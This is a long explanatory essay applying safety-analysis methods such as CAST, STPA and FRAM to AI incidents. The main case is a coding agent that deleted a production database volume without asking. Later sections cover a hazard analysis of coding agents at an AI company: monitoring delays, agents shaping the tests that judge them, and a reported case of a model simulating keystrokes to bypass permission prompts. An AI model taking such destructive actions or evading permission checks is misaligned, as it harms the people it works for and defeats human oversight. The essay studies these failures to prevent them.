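The agent gave an unsafe command and did not take the safe action of asking the engineer. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. If so, its process model was wrong, because it mistook a production volume for a staging volume. This explanation is weak evidence because, like reasoning text, it may not reflect how the model arrived at the command. But it fits the action, since wiping a test volume is ordinary. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a Railway customer, tlonny, mentions doing it often. The exchange with Railway would not have corrected the mistake, because the interface did not report a volume's environment before deleting it. An investigator would first want to know where the agent got the volume's identifier and whether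 it carried a label, which Crane does not explain.

The safety rules quoted in the post did not all clearly cover the deletion, although Crane thinks the agent broke every rule it had. One rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent used a different program to delete the volume through Railway's interface, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion. Anyone who knew the rule's purpose would have extended it to databases, as the agent itself did when it explained the deletion afterwards. A second rule, against guessing, did cover the deletion, but it was too general for any software to enforce.

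The engineers had stored a powerful token in an ordinary file. In Crane's process model, a token created for domains could only manage domains, and Railway's token page did not warn otherwise. Crane also believed the volume backups protected against deletion. The documentation mentions the problem in a list of caveats at the end of the page, but writing that PocketOS should have read it would be one of Henderson's signs of hindsight bias. An analyst using CAST asks instead why a customer could set up backups, see them listed on the dashboard and never learn that they would be deleted with the data.

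A larger gap in the evidence is whether anyone approved the deletion. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, terminal commands need the user's approval by default, and the agent deleted the volume with a terminal command. Either someone had switched on automatic approval, someone approved this command, or the prompt failed. Crane mentions no prompt, so automatic approval seems the most likely, but that is an inference. PocketOS would have had an understandable reason to switch it on, since Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* describes approving every action as tedious and notes that most teams block dangerous operations automatically instead.

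Cursor's product let the agent read files without approval, which is probably how it came across the token. Cursor warns in its documentation that written rules are suggestions to the model and guarantee nothing, that the list of pre-approved commands is "best-effort", and that an agent has the same access as the person running it. Crane quotes other Cursor material that promises "Destructive Guardrails" to stop commands that could alter production systems. The two descriptions are compatible if customers keep the prompts on or write their own blocking code, and Cursor's process model may have included the assumption that they do. Cursor had received feedback that contradicted this assumption. In *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum about another deletion, a reply calls destructive commands outside the project folder a known issue and explains that the product's file protection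 does not apply to terminal commands. Crane also cites a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, after an agent had kept running commands despite an instruction to stop. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

Railway carried out the deletion at once, without asking for confirmation, although it already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours for people using the dashboard. Abdelwahab explains that the interface had always run commands from authenticated programs immediately because automated scripts relied on it. The process model was that a caller with a valid token intends the commands it sends. That is a fair assumption about a script that an engineer wrote and tested, but an agent, as Abdelwahab puts it, works from an interpretation of a task, and the interpretation can drift.

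Railway's management may also have misunderstood its own product. Crane quotes Cooper as first replying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for it. If the quotation is accurate, the head of the company thought this route had a safeguard that it lacked.

The two companies also disagree about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token effectively has full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. But Abdelwahab concedes that the page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. Both can be partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But managing the live site's domains presumably requires a production token, and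 none of the tokens Abdelwahab describes was limited to particular operations. Crane might therefore have chosen the narrowest suitable token and still stored one that could delete the database.

### Step 4: flaws in the whole structure

Every party relied on a check that belonged to someone else. Cursor left it to the user to approve dangerous commands or block them with code. PocketOS trusted Cursor's guardrails and Railway's backups, and Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Railway trusted whoever held the token. Nobody was responsible for checking, just before the deletion, whether the volume was in production.

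The protections also depended on the route. The dashboard had confirmations and a delay because people used it, while the programming interface had neither because scripts used it. Then agents began to use the interface built for scripts, although they make mistakes as people do. The fourth step of CAST is meant to find gradual changes like this one. A growing share of users no longer passed through the safeguards, even though no one had removed them. Railway was trying to attract these users, and Crane notes that the day before the accident it had promoted a service for connecting agents to its platform. Abdelwahab presents this service as the safer route, with short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, but Crane argues that it relies on the same permissions as the old one. The published accounts do not resolve this disagreement.

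Railway had received a warning well before the deletion at PocketOS. In the forum thread about test volumes, tlonny worried about wiping production by accident "only to discover backups are gone too". The replies dealt with workarounds for one customer. In an industry with a working safety information system, the message would have reached whoever decided how backups were stored.

Poor communication slowed the recovery more than technology did. Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, who had by then waited more than a day. Crane's post is inconsistent about this contact, since Crane quotes a reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. But if restoring the data took half an hour, most of the harm to the rental firms came from the delay in reaching somebody who knew about the off-site copies and could use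 them.

### Step 5: recommendations

Railway made the most important change within days. Every volume deletion, however requested, now waits 48 hours, and so does the deletion of the volume's backups. The delay helps whether an agent, an engineer or a script made the mistake, and nobody needs to know why the agent acted as it did. However, somebody has to notice the deletion within two days. The backups are also still not separated from the data, so their loss is only postponed. As of August 2026, Railway's *Postgres backups restores* still stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and it recommended a different kind of copy to guard against that.

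Crane asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to specific operations, backups stored elsewhere, and published commitments on recovery. A confirmation that requires typing the volume's name would stop a tired engineer but not an agent, which can type the name itself. Approval by text message or email works only if the agent has no access to those messages. Crane also wants safeguards built into the services that agents call, since a model may ignore a written rule. Cursor's documentation makes the same point and describes "hooks", pieces of code that can inspect each terminal command and block it.

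An analyst using CAST would also assign each change to someone and check its effect. PocketOS could copy its database to a second provider and have a named engineer restore it every month. Railway could count how many deletions customers undo within the 48 hours, as a measure of near misses. It could also give customers an emergency contact with authority to start a recovery. Cursor could report how many of its users run agents with approval switched off. That number matters more now that the default, according to a later version of Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, has changed to Auto-review, which runs commands without asking if they are on an approved list.

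### CAST on other AI systems

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has applied CAST to a wider range of AI incidents. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) sorts 100 cases of tangible harm or near misses from the AI Incident Database into 7 types of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injury or death and damage to property, mostly from AI systems that move, and the usual hazard was a failure to keep a minimum distance. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits came next, mainly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the hazard was a wrongful penalty or a withheld benefit.

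Few of these systems were LLM agents, so we can learn little about deleted databases from the counts. A more useful finding is that neither the losses nor the hazards were unique to AI. For example, people lost benefits through bad decisions long before computers made those decisions. Walsh and Schulker suggest that AI may instead make a difference in the unsafe control actions and the scenarios that lead to them.

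They then worked through all five steps on one case. A health system used a model to choose patients for a programme of extra care, automatically enrolling those above the 97th percentile of risk and referring those above the 55th to a doctor. Developers had trained the model to predict future costs from insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score. Some groups use less care than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are.

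The analysis covers four controllers. The engineers used costs to measure need because they had no better measure and knew little of the medical and social context. The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see. The model predicted claims, as its developers had trained it to. The doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias in their own referrals. None of the four received feedback on how the model performed in use. Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting something closer to need, such as the number of chronic conditions, bringing medical experts into the design, publishing the results by group, and trying other divisions of labour between model and doctor. The model could advise and the doctor decide, for example, but they caution that this works only if the doctor does not share the model's bias. Kroll and colleagues, who discuss the same model, add that its developers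 were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it.

### AcciMap

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap, a related but looser method, in the late 1990s. The analyst draws a chart with a row for each level of society, typically government, regulators, company management, operational management, front-line work and equipment. Each decision or event goes in its row, and arrows connect it to whatever it made possible. On a map of the PocketOS accident, the agent's command and the stored token would sit near the bottom. Arrows would lead down to them from Railway's decision to delay only dashboard deletions and from Cursor's decision to let users switch off approval. The top rows would hold any rules on how cloud providers must handle deletions, or a note that nobody had found any.

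An AcciMap fits on a page and quickly shows how far up the hierarchy an accident's causes go. But it has no equivalent of the process model and does not prompt the analyst to ask what feedback each party was missing. An AcciMap of the PocketOS accident could easily include the token but leave out Crane's mistaken belief about it, which a better warning would correct.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

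Whether STAMP needs changing for AI is an open question. In ordinary software, engineers specify both the control algorithm and the process model. An investigator of the Mars Polar Lander can find the code that treats a signal from the legs as a landing, but no engineer at Anthropic wrote a line that treats a volume as part of staging. Training produced that behaviour, no document specifies it completely, and the same input may lead to a different command the next time. In the third step of CAST, investigators ask what the controller took to be true, and for an agent there may be no stable answer.

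Kroll and colleagues argue that existing safety methods can be used on AI, despite its novelty, because risk arises from the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology, and an analyst can study that arrangement whatever its components are. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) likewise applies STPA to the system in which a model is deployed. The PocketOS case partly supports this approach. The token, the instant deletion and the backups on the same volume were hazards regardless of what went on inside the model, and nearly all the recommendations concern them.

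STAMP has also always included people, who are controllers that nobody specified. CAST works out a doctor's process model from what the doctor saw, did and said. Investigators can interview the doctor, who probably believed the same thing about risk scores on Thursday as on Friday. An agent's assumption, however, may last for only a single run, and its later explanation is newly generated text.

Comparison with the hospital case suggests that the difficulty begins with training. The hospital model's behaviour was also learned, but its developers had trained it to predict one quantity, and analysts could trace the harm to that choice. A general-purpose language model goes through several kinds of training on a very wide range of material, and nobody can point to the part that made it delete a volume.

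It would help to change the method modestly so that investigators run an agent many times and count how often it does something, as with the Hartley invoice. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities suit neither software nor people, but these frequencies can be measured. An investigator could repeatedly give PocketOS's agent the same files and the same error, with and without the word "production" in the volume's name. If the agent deleted the volume less often with the word present, the investigator could record in the third step that a missing label makes the deletion more likely, without claiming anything about what the agent believed. The figures would hold only for that situation and that version of the model, so the control structure would have to treat every model update as a change that needs new tests. No one has published such runs for PocketOS, and the agent's assumption about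 staging remains a hypothesis.

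## Hazard analysis of a coding agent before any accident

The hazards at PocketOS all existed before the agent sent its command, so an analyst could have found them in advance. Carlucci and colleagues tried three hazard analysis methods on an AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. The stakes differ there because the agent may be able to change the software that monitors it or the programs that train and evaluate AI models.

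The hazard analysis aims to prevent "loss of control", defined as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI system makes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. An ordinary bug matters only if it plausibly contributes to loss of control.

The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from safety policies and risk reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from laws in California and the European Union. They gave it respectable safeguards, including monitoring of the agent's sessions, human review of code before it is merged, restrictions on what the agent can run, and channels for reporting problems. They then examined what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

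They decided against calculating the risk because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of how often models are inclined to misbehave are still immature. They also chose not to use fault trees, because a gradual loss of control may not start with a single event.

### STPA: losses, hazards and controllers

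STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same accident model as CAST but starts from losses that have not happened yet. In the first of its four steps, the analyst lists the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the AI company, these are the loss of intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's own code and infrastructure.

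The analyst then works back from losses to hazards. For Leveson and Thomas, a hazard must be a state of the system itself, not of its surroundings. A nuclear plant's designers cannot choose the wind direction, for instance, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. They advise against naming broken parts at this stage, because it narrows the search too early. Carlucci and colleagues arrive at eight hazards:

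- The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
- Its output goes into use without effective independent checks.
- Monitoring data reaches people only after automatic filtering.
- The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy.
- The agent gets a task beyond what anyone has tested it for.
- The agent acts faster than its overseers can notice and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
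- Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or reversal.

Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint. If the hazard is that the agent acts faster than its overseers can respond, the constraint is that oversight must be faster than any safety-relevant action by the agent. If the company breaches this constraint, a second one requires it to slow the agent down or hold its output until the overseers catch up. A third covers recovery after harm.

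In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, which here has three controllers. The software engineer can give the agent instructions, change its permissions or stop it. A safety and security team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent controls the company's codebase by writing code and running commands.

### An order to stop that comes too late

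The third step examines each control action for the unsafe forms described in the previous section. Seven control actions yield 22 unsafe ones. For example, an engineer may leave excessive permissions in place, the agent may keep writing code after someone has cancelled the task, or the safety team may stop the agent only after it has produced something dangerous.

The fourth step is to work out how that could happen. A controller may decide badly despite good feedback, or the feedback may be wrong or late. An order may also fail to arrive, or arrive without having the expected effect. Carlucci and colleagues link the late order to four scenarios, which a hypothetical example set on one morning can illustrate.

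At 10:00 the agent finishes a change that opens a security hole. A reviewer accepts it at 10:10 and automatic systems begin to use it. The monitoring model has flagged the session, but the flag is among hundreds of routine ones, and a member of the safety team doesn't read it until 10:30. (OpenAI has reported a half-hour review delay for its own monitoring.) This person recognises the danger at once but needs a manager's agreement, and the manager is in a meeting until 11:15. The order to stop then works as intended, but it comes about an hour too late to keep the change out of use.

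The scenarios are delayed feedback, a signal missed among many others, procedural delay, and output that has already spread before the order to stop arrives. All four can occur without a broken component, and they seem to need different fixes. Letting the person on duty stop the agent without anyone else's approval would save 45 minutes, but the faulty code would still have been in use for 20 minutes. Holding each change until the monitoring result is in would prevent the harm but slow the work.

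That last repair is the second constraint on speed. A reader might miss the connection because the paper's table links the late order to excessive permissions, unchecked output and mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard of speed. This is probably an oversight, which is easy to make in an analysis with so many cross-references.

A language model generated about 250 scenarios for this analysis, which the researchers checked, and a second instance grouped them into the 35 types in the published table. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios get considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to language-model analysis tools and finds hazards in their use, including unlogged model calls and reports that go out with unresolved validation errors.

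### From hazards to limits that software can enforce

STPA produces written requirements, but a model may disregard written rules, as one did at PocketOS. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting the requirements into rules that a separate program checks before each tool call.

One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works correctly.

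The analysis begins with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so disclosure is a loss, and the other attendees value prompt notice, so a late update is also a loss. Doshi and colleagues derive two exact rules from these losses. The first is that an event's details must be kept from anyone not attending it, information derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. The second is that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

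The checking program can then block a sequence of tool calls, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. To apply the rules, the program needs labels, such as "private" or "public" on an event's title. Doshi and colleagues want tool providers to supply these labels through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for building logical models, whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found a leak without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify people. The test covered only a model of the calendar agent, because the program that would intercept real tool calls had not yet been built. The result also depends on correct labels, since a sensitive title labelled "public" would pass.

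Rules can also contradict each other. One cautious option in the paper forbids the agent from sending email after it has listed the events. But the agent would normally list events to find the conflict, and the second rule then requires it to send an email. Another option in the paper avoids this problem by hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. Coding agents are a harder case because a terminal is a single tool that can run almost any command. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume through a terminal, and a label on the terminal would not have distinguished that deletion from a harmless command.

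### STECA: reading published policies for missing controllers

An outsider who applies STPA has to guess at parts of a company's control structure. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) treats the missing parts as findings. Fleming introduced it for aerospace projects in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015) because older hazard methods work best late in development. The paper *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (2015) lists finding unwritten assumptions among its aims.

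The analyst starts from a "concept of operations", an early description of who will control a system and how. For every control action in this description, the analyst records who takes it, what it affects and what feedback comes back. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' policies, their reports and the law. They first marked each element as stated, implied or absent, and did not count silence about universal industry practices as a gap. This gave them 15 controllers, 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. They then compared the resulting requirements with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each requirement met, violated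 or unknown. They treat each unknown as something the company ought to disclose. The paper gives no totals for this second step, so readers cannot tell how many requirements the evidence contradicted.

The published material is fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement, where most of the gaps concern quantities, such as whether a half-hour delay is short enough. It has much less detail about who is in charge, and names nobody as responsible for setting the agent's access to sensitive systems, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing a model or reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires those reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

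The documents also omit who writes and revises the rules for four safeguards: access controls, the list of permitted commands, automatic security tests and the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent runs. They do describe how each safeguard enforces its rules. Code reviewers judge one change at a time. If a company grants fifty small exceptions over a year, each may look reasonable to whoever approves it, but nobody has the job of looking at all fifty together.

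Carlucci and colleagues also point out that the documents say who may expand a model's deployment but not who may reduce it. An executive safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete. The documents mention an ability to pause, restrict or replace a model if confidence in it falls, but they do not name anyone who may use it.

The paper's table weakens this point a little, because it also gives the safety officer general "scaling decisions", which include restricting deployment. The clearer gap is in the authority to withdraw a model already in use when confidence drops. Uncertainty over who may act can cause an order to stop to arrive late.

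A company may well have such a person without having said so publicly, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. It could also appear to close the gap by adding a job title to its policy, without giving the holder any way to act quickly. STECA is therefore most useful for deciding what to ask a company.

### Accidents from small failures, or from none

Even a complete control structure may not prevent every accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument for this after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. After a relief valve failed, pressure rose in one part of the plant but fell in the reactor core. The operators responded to the rising pressure by reducing the emergency cooling. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow pointed out that at least some experts had recommended this response some months earlier.

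Perrow's theory depends on two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that people cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others. Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will eventually combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Such accidents are "normal" because they come from the system's design, even if they are rare. Perrow concluded that some systems with catastrophic potential should not exist.

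Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as an "unexpected interaction of two or more failures" where everyone has tried hard to be safe. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because they were poorly managed. Dulac and colleagues also include accidents in which every part works, as on the Mars Polar Lander.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others, and called them high-reliability organisations. They argued that such organisations give safety a high priority, pay close attention to small problems, and let experienced front-line staff depart from a rule when the situation requires it.

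Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that examples cannot settle this dispute. A plane crash seems to support Perrow, and the long decline in crashes seems to support the other side. They also think both sides treat coupling carelessly. Perrow classes aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flying is very safe. Mining has always been dangerous, though it ranks lower on both scales. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake.

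The high-reliability studies have another weakness as a model for AI companies. The researchers say that staff in the organisations they studied knew almost everything technical about their work, but nobody knows a large language model that well.

Coupling is largely a design choice, which is the most useful point in this debate for a coding agent. A token that works in both staging and production couples the two tightly. Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion loosens the coupling by giving people time to respond to a mistake they did not foresee. Adding another safeguard does not always make a system safer. Dulac and colleagues describe a reactor in Michigan that partially melted down in 1966 after a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

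Loose coupling also has a drawback, because warnings travel slowly. In 1977, operators at a plant near Toledo, Ohio, made the same cooling mistake that operators at Three Mile Island made later. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. According to Perrow, it took nineteen months and the Three Mile Island accident for the company to send the warning. The department that had the memo treated it as one low-priority matter among many, which Perrow thinks looks wrong only in hindsight. Safety teams at AI companies similarly have to decide which of many warnings matter most. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts on its internal agents in five months.

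### FRAM: ordinary variation that adds up

FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, looks for accidents that grow out of normal work. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, each with up to six aspects. Take the function "approve payments" at the wholesaler:

- **Input**, which starts the function or which it transforms: the batch of forty payments.
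- **Output**, its result: the approved payments.
- **Precondition**, which must hold first: the agent has matched the invoices to orders.
- **Resource**, which the function uses up: the finance manager's attention.
- **Control**, which regulates it: the rule that payments over £5,000 need approval.
- **Time**, any limit on when it happens: the bank's afternoon deadline.

The output of one function is often an input, control or resource for another. The analyst asks how each output normally varies in quality and timing, and what happens if several vary in an unhelpful direction at once. It is normal for a manager to skim a batch on a busy day and for an agent to write a brief summary, but together these may let through an error that would have been caught if only one of them had happened. Hollnagel calls this combined effect resonance.

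Carlucci and colleagues model the AI company with six functions.

| Function | Who performs it | How it normally varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | From precise instructions to a terse request, and from reading each command to approving by reflex |
| Generate and run code changes | Agent and scaffold | From sound code to subtle errors with a plausible explanation |
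| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automatic checks, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | From careful examination to quick approval |
| Monitor the agent | Monitoring models and analysts | From an accurate, timely risk score to one that is wrong or late |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Treated as stable during one task, but liable to drift over months |

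Integration is the most exposed function. Its reviewer has to combine the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score. The score may come after the decision, because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after a session ends.

The model yields four patterns. One is a slow, correlated drift of the safeguards. Staff add exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent produces more and more code. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all respond to the same pressure for productivity and weaken controls that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose the reviewer and the monitor each miss one dangerous change in ten, independently of each other. Together they miss one in a hundred. If a year of small relaxations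 raises each figure to three in ten, they miss nine in a hundred. Each safeguard has become three times worse and the pair nine times worse. (The figures are invented.)

A change of model can suddenly create a similar gap. The company has tuned its monitoring to the old model's behaviour, and a new one may be more capable or make different mistakes. The danger is greatest if staff get the new model before the company has finished testing it or updated the monitoring.

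The codebase can also fill up with the agent's own work. The agent reads existing code as context for its next task, so its earlier code influences what it writes later. It also writes tests and documentation, which reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agent wrongly believes that a login never needs to expire, it may write a test that requires this, and an engineer's later correction will fail the test. The agent has then influenced the standard for judging its work, which is one of the eight STPA hazards, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

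In the remaining pattern, the agent's explanation anchors the reviewer. The reviewer receives the code and the explanation together, and someone who has just read that a security check is redundant tends to look for confirmation. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. If they are right, giving reviewers more time will not be enough, and a company might do better to show them the code before the explanation.

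All four are plausible, and the drift resembles what safety researchers have seen in other industries, but nobody has confirmed any of them in an AI company. FRAM is meant for observing work as people do it, whereas Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents, which describe work as its managers imagine it. They discarded two candidate patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. This is a useful check on plausibility, but it does not replace watching reviewers at work.

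FRAM also assumes that machines' behaviour varies little compared with people's. An agent's behaviour varies about as much as a person's, but at machine speed. Carlucci and colleagues therefore had to override the assumption, and they suggest that the method needs a formal extension.

FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job. It would not cover an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitor. This matters in practice because the public documents used in the analysis record models getting round restrictions, in one case by simulating keystrokes to bypass permission prompts. None of the four patterns requires such behaviour, so the risks they describe would remain even with a perfectly cooperative agent.

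FRAM and STPA also come from rival schools. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that Hollnagel's account of conventional safety engineering bears little resemblance to what engineers do. Carlucci and colleagues use both methods without taking sides. This seems reasonable, because they used STPA to find where an order could come too late and FRAM to find how the people giving it might gradually stop looking.

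### A list without a ranking

The three methods give the company dozens of items in no order of importance. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank them because estimates of likelihood and severity made from public documents would look more exact than they are. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking STPA results by the losses they lead to. This would not help much here because five of the eight hazards each lead to at least five of the six losses.

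A company could do the ranking with its own records. Carlucci and colleagues propose tracking the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions to permissions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. If exceptions accumulate while reviewers can't keep up with the code, the drift they describe is probably under way. Regulators rarely ask for such figures. Because some of the figures would help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

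## Whether different analysts reach the same findings

Carlucci and colleagues expected that other analysts would find somewhat different hazards in the same AI company. Safety researchers have measured such differences. They test reliability, the extent to which repeating an analysis gives the same findings, by comparing the results of two analysts, or of one analyst on two occasions. Validity, the extent to which the findings are correct, is harder to test because there is no definitive account of an accident's causes, so researchers usually use an expert's analysis as the reference. Later events could also serve as a check, for example if a firm fixes every cause identified in an analysis and the accident happens again.

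### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two analysts separately go through a list of 100 possible factors in the wholesaler's wrong payment. Each ticks ten, and four of their choices are the same. They agree on 88 of the 100 factors, but 84 of those are factors that neither thought relevant.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If each analyst ticked a tenth of the list at random, both would tick a given factor 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would leave it blank 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. They would therefore agree on 82% of the list by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

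(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two people.

### Sorting causes with HFACS

HFACS, which sorts human causes into four levels and 19 categories, has had the most tests of agreement between analysts. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 95 short statements of causes from real accident reports to 125 people trained in the system. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.79 on the level but 0.67 on the category. It fell to 0.46 for decision errors and 0.51 for inadequate supervision.

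The coders split over one statement in particular. About 36% classified it as a known problem that supervisors had left alone, 34% as inadequate supervision, 14% as poor communication and 10% as badly planned operations. These classifications suggest different fixes. A firm told that supervisors left a known problem alone will look at what happens to staff reports, while one told that communication was poor may arrange a briefing.

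A score of 0.67 counts as substantial on the common scale, but on a stricter scale that Ergai also applied, scores from 0.67 to 0.79 are tentative and nine of the 19 categories are unreliable. The journal version, by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), concluded that HFACS is reliable but that training could be improved.

Agreement was much worse on a version used by the US Department of Defense, which adds nearly 150 detailed codes below the categories. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 officers code an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. The average kappa was a respectable 0.75, but at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes that anyone had selected as causes. Working in teams did not help. O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 students on a military course for aviation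 safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. At least half of the groups agreed on 91% of the codes nobody needed but on only 14.6% of those they selected. A good overall score can therefore hide disagreement about what caused the accident, even when the score corrects for chance.

This led to a dispute over the whole system. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS. In a letter to the journal, Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force's safety centre, objected that eight of the papers had not specifically examined reliability and that five of the other six had found it lacking. The Air Force had already stopped coding its less serious ground accidents for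 this reason. Shappell replied that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS and that the Air Force would have been wiser to cut them than to drop the system.

Shappell is probably right that the extra codes caused much of the disagreement between analysts. But Ergai's coders also had an easier job, because somebody had already picked the causes out of the reports, whereas O'Connor and Walker's students had to find them in the evidence. Without the detail, two analysts may agree that an accident involved "unsafe supervision", but the firm won't know from that what to change.

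### Several analyses of one accident

With AcciMap and CAST, the analyst has to work out how the causes relate as well as sort them. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two that used STAMP, the accident model behind CAST, shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between the two methods was only 8%.

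The 8% may not measure validity, as Filho and colleagues take it to, because an AcciMap records decisions and events while a STAMP analysis records failures of control and feedback, so two correct analyses could have little in common. The percentages also depend on how one counts. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) reported 61% and 31% in an earlier conference version of the same comparison, presumably because someone has to judge whether two differently worded factors are the same.

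*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) is the largest direct test of these methods. Thirty safety practitioners analysed the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. At a one-day workshop, they used AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches causes to a network of tasks. For each method, they received training, practised on a ferry disaster and then had an hour to analyse the Uber accident alone under exam conditions. They repeated the whole process four weeks later.

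The researchers compared the analyses of ten of the more experienced participants pair by pair, and compared each of the 30 participants' analyses with that person's earlier work. They measured agreement with a correlation, where 1 means the analyses are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and 0.8 counts as strong.

| Method | What the analysts received | Between analysts (median) | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) |
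|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 37 factors to place on eight levels and connect with arrows | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| CAST | 17 factors and a finished control structure | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| AcciNet | 35 factors and a finished network of 19 tasks | 0.34 | 0.48 |

None of the methods came near 0.8, even when people were repeating their own work. Agreement was lowest on the arrows in the AcciMaps. In a typical comparison, one analyst had drawn about a quarter of another's arrows, and four of the 30 participants drew mostly the same arrows as they had a month earlier. This is a serious weakness because the arrows distinguish an AcciMap from a list.

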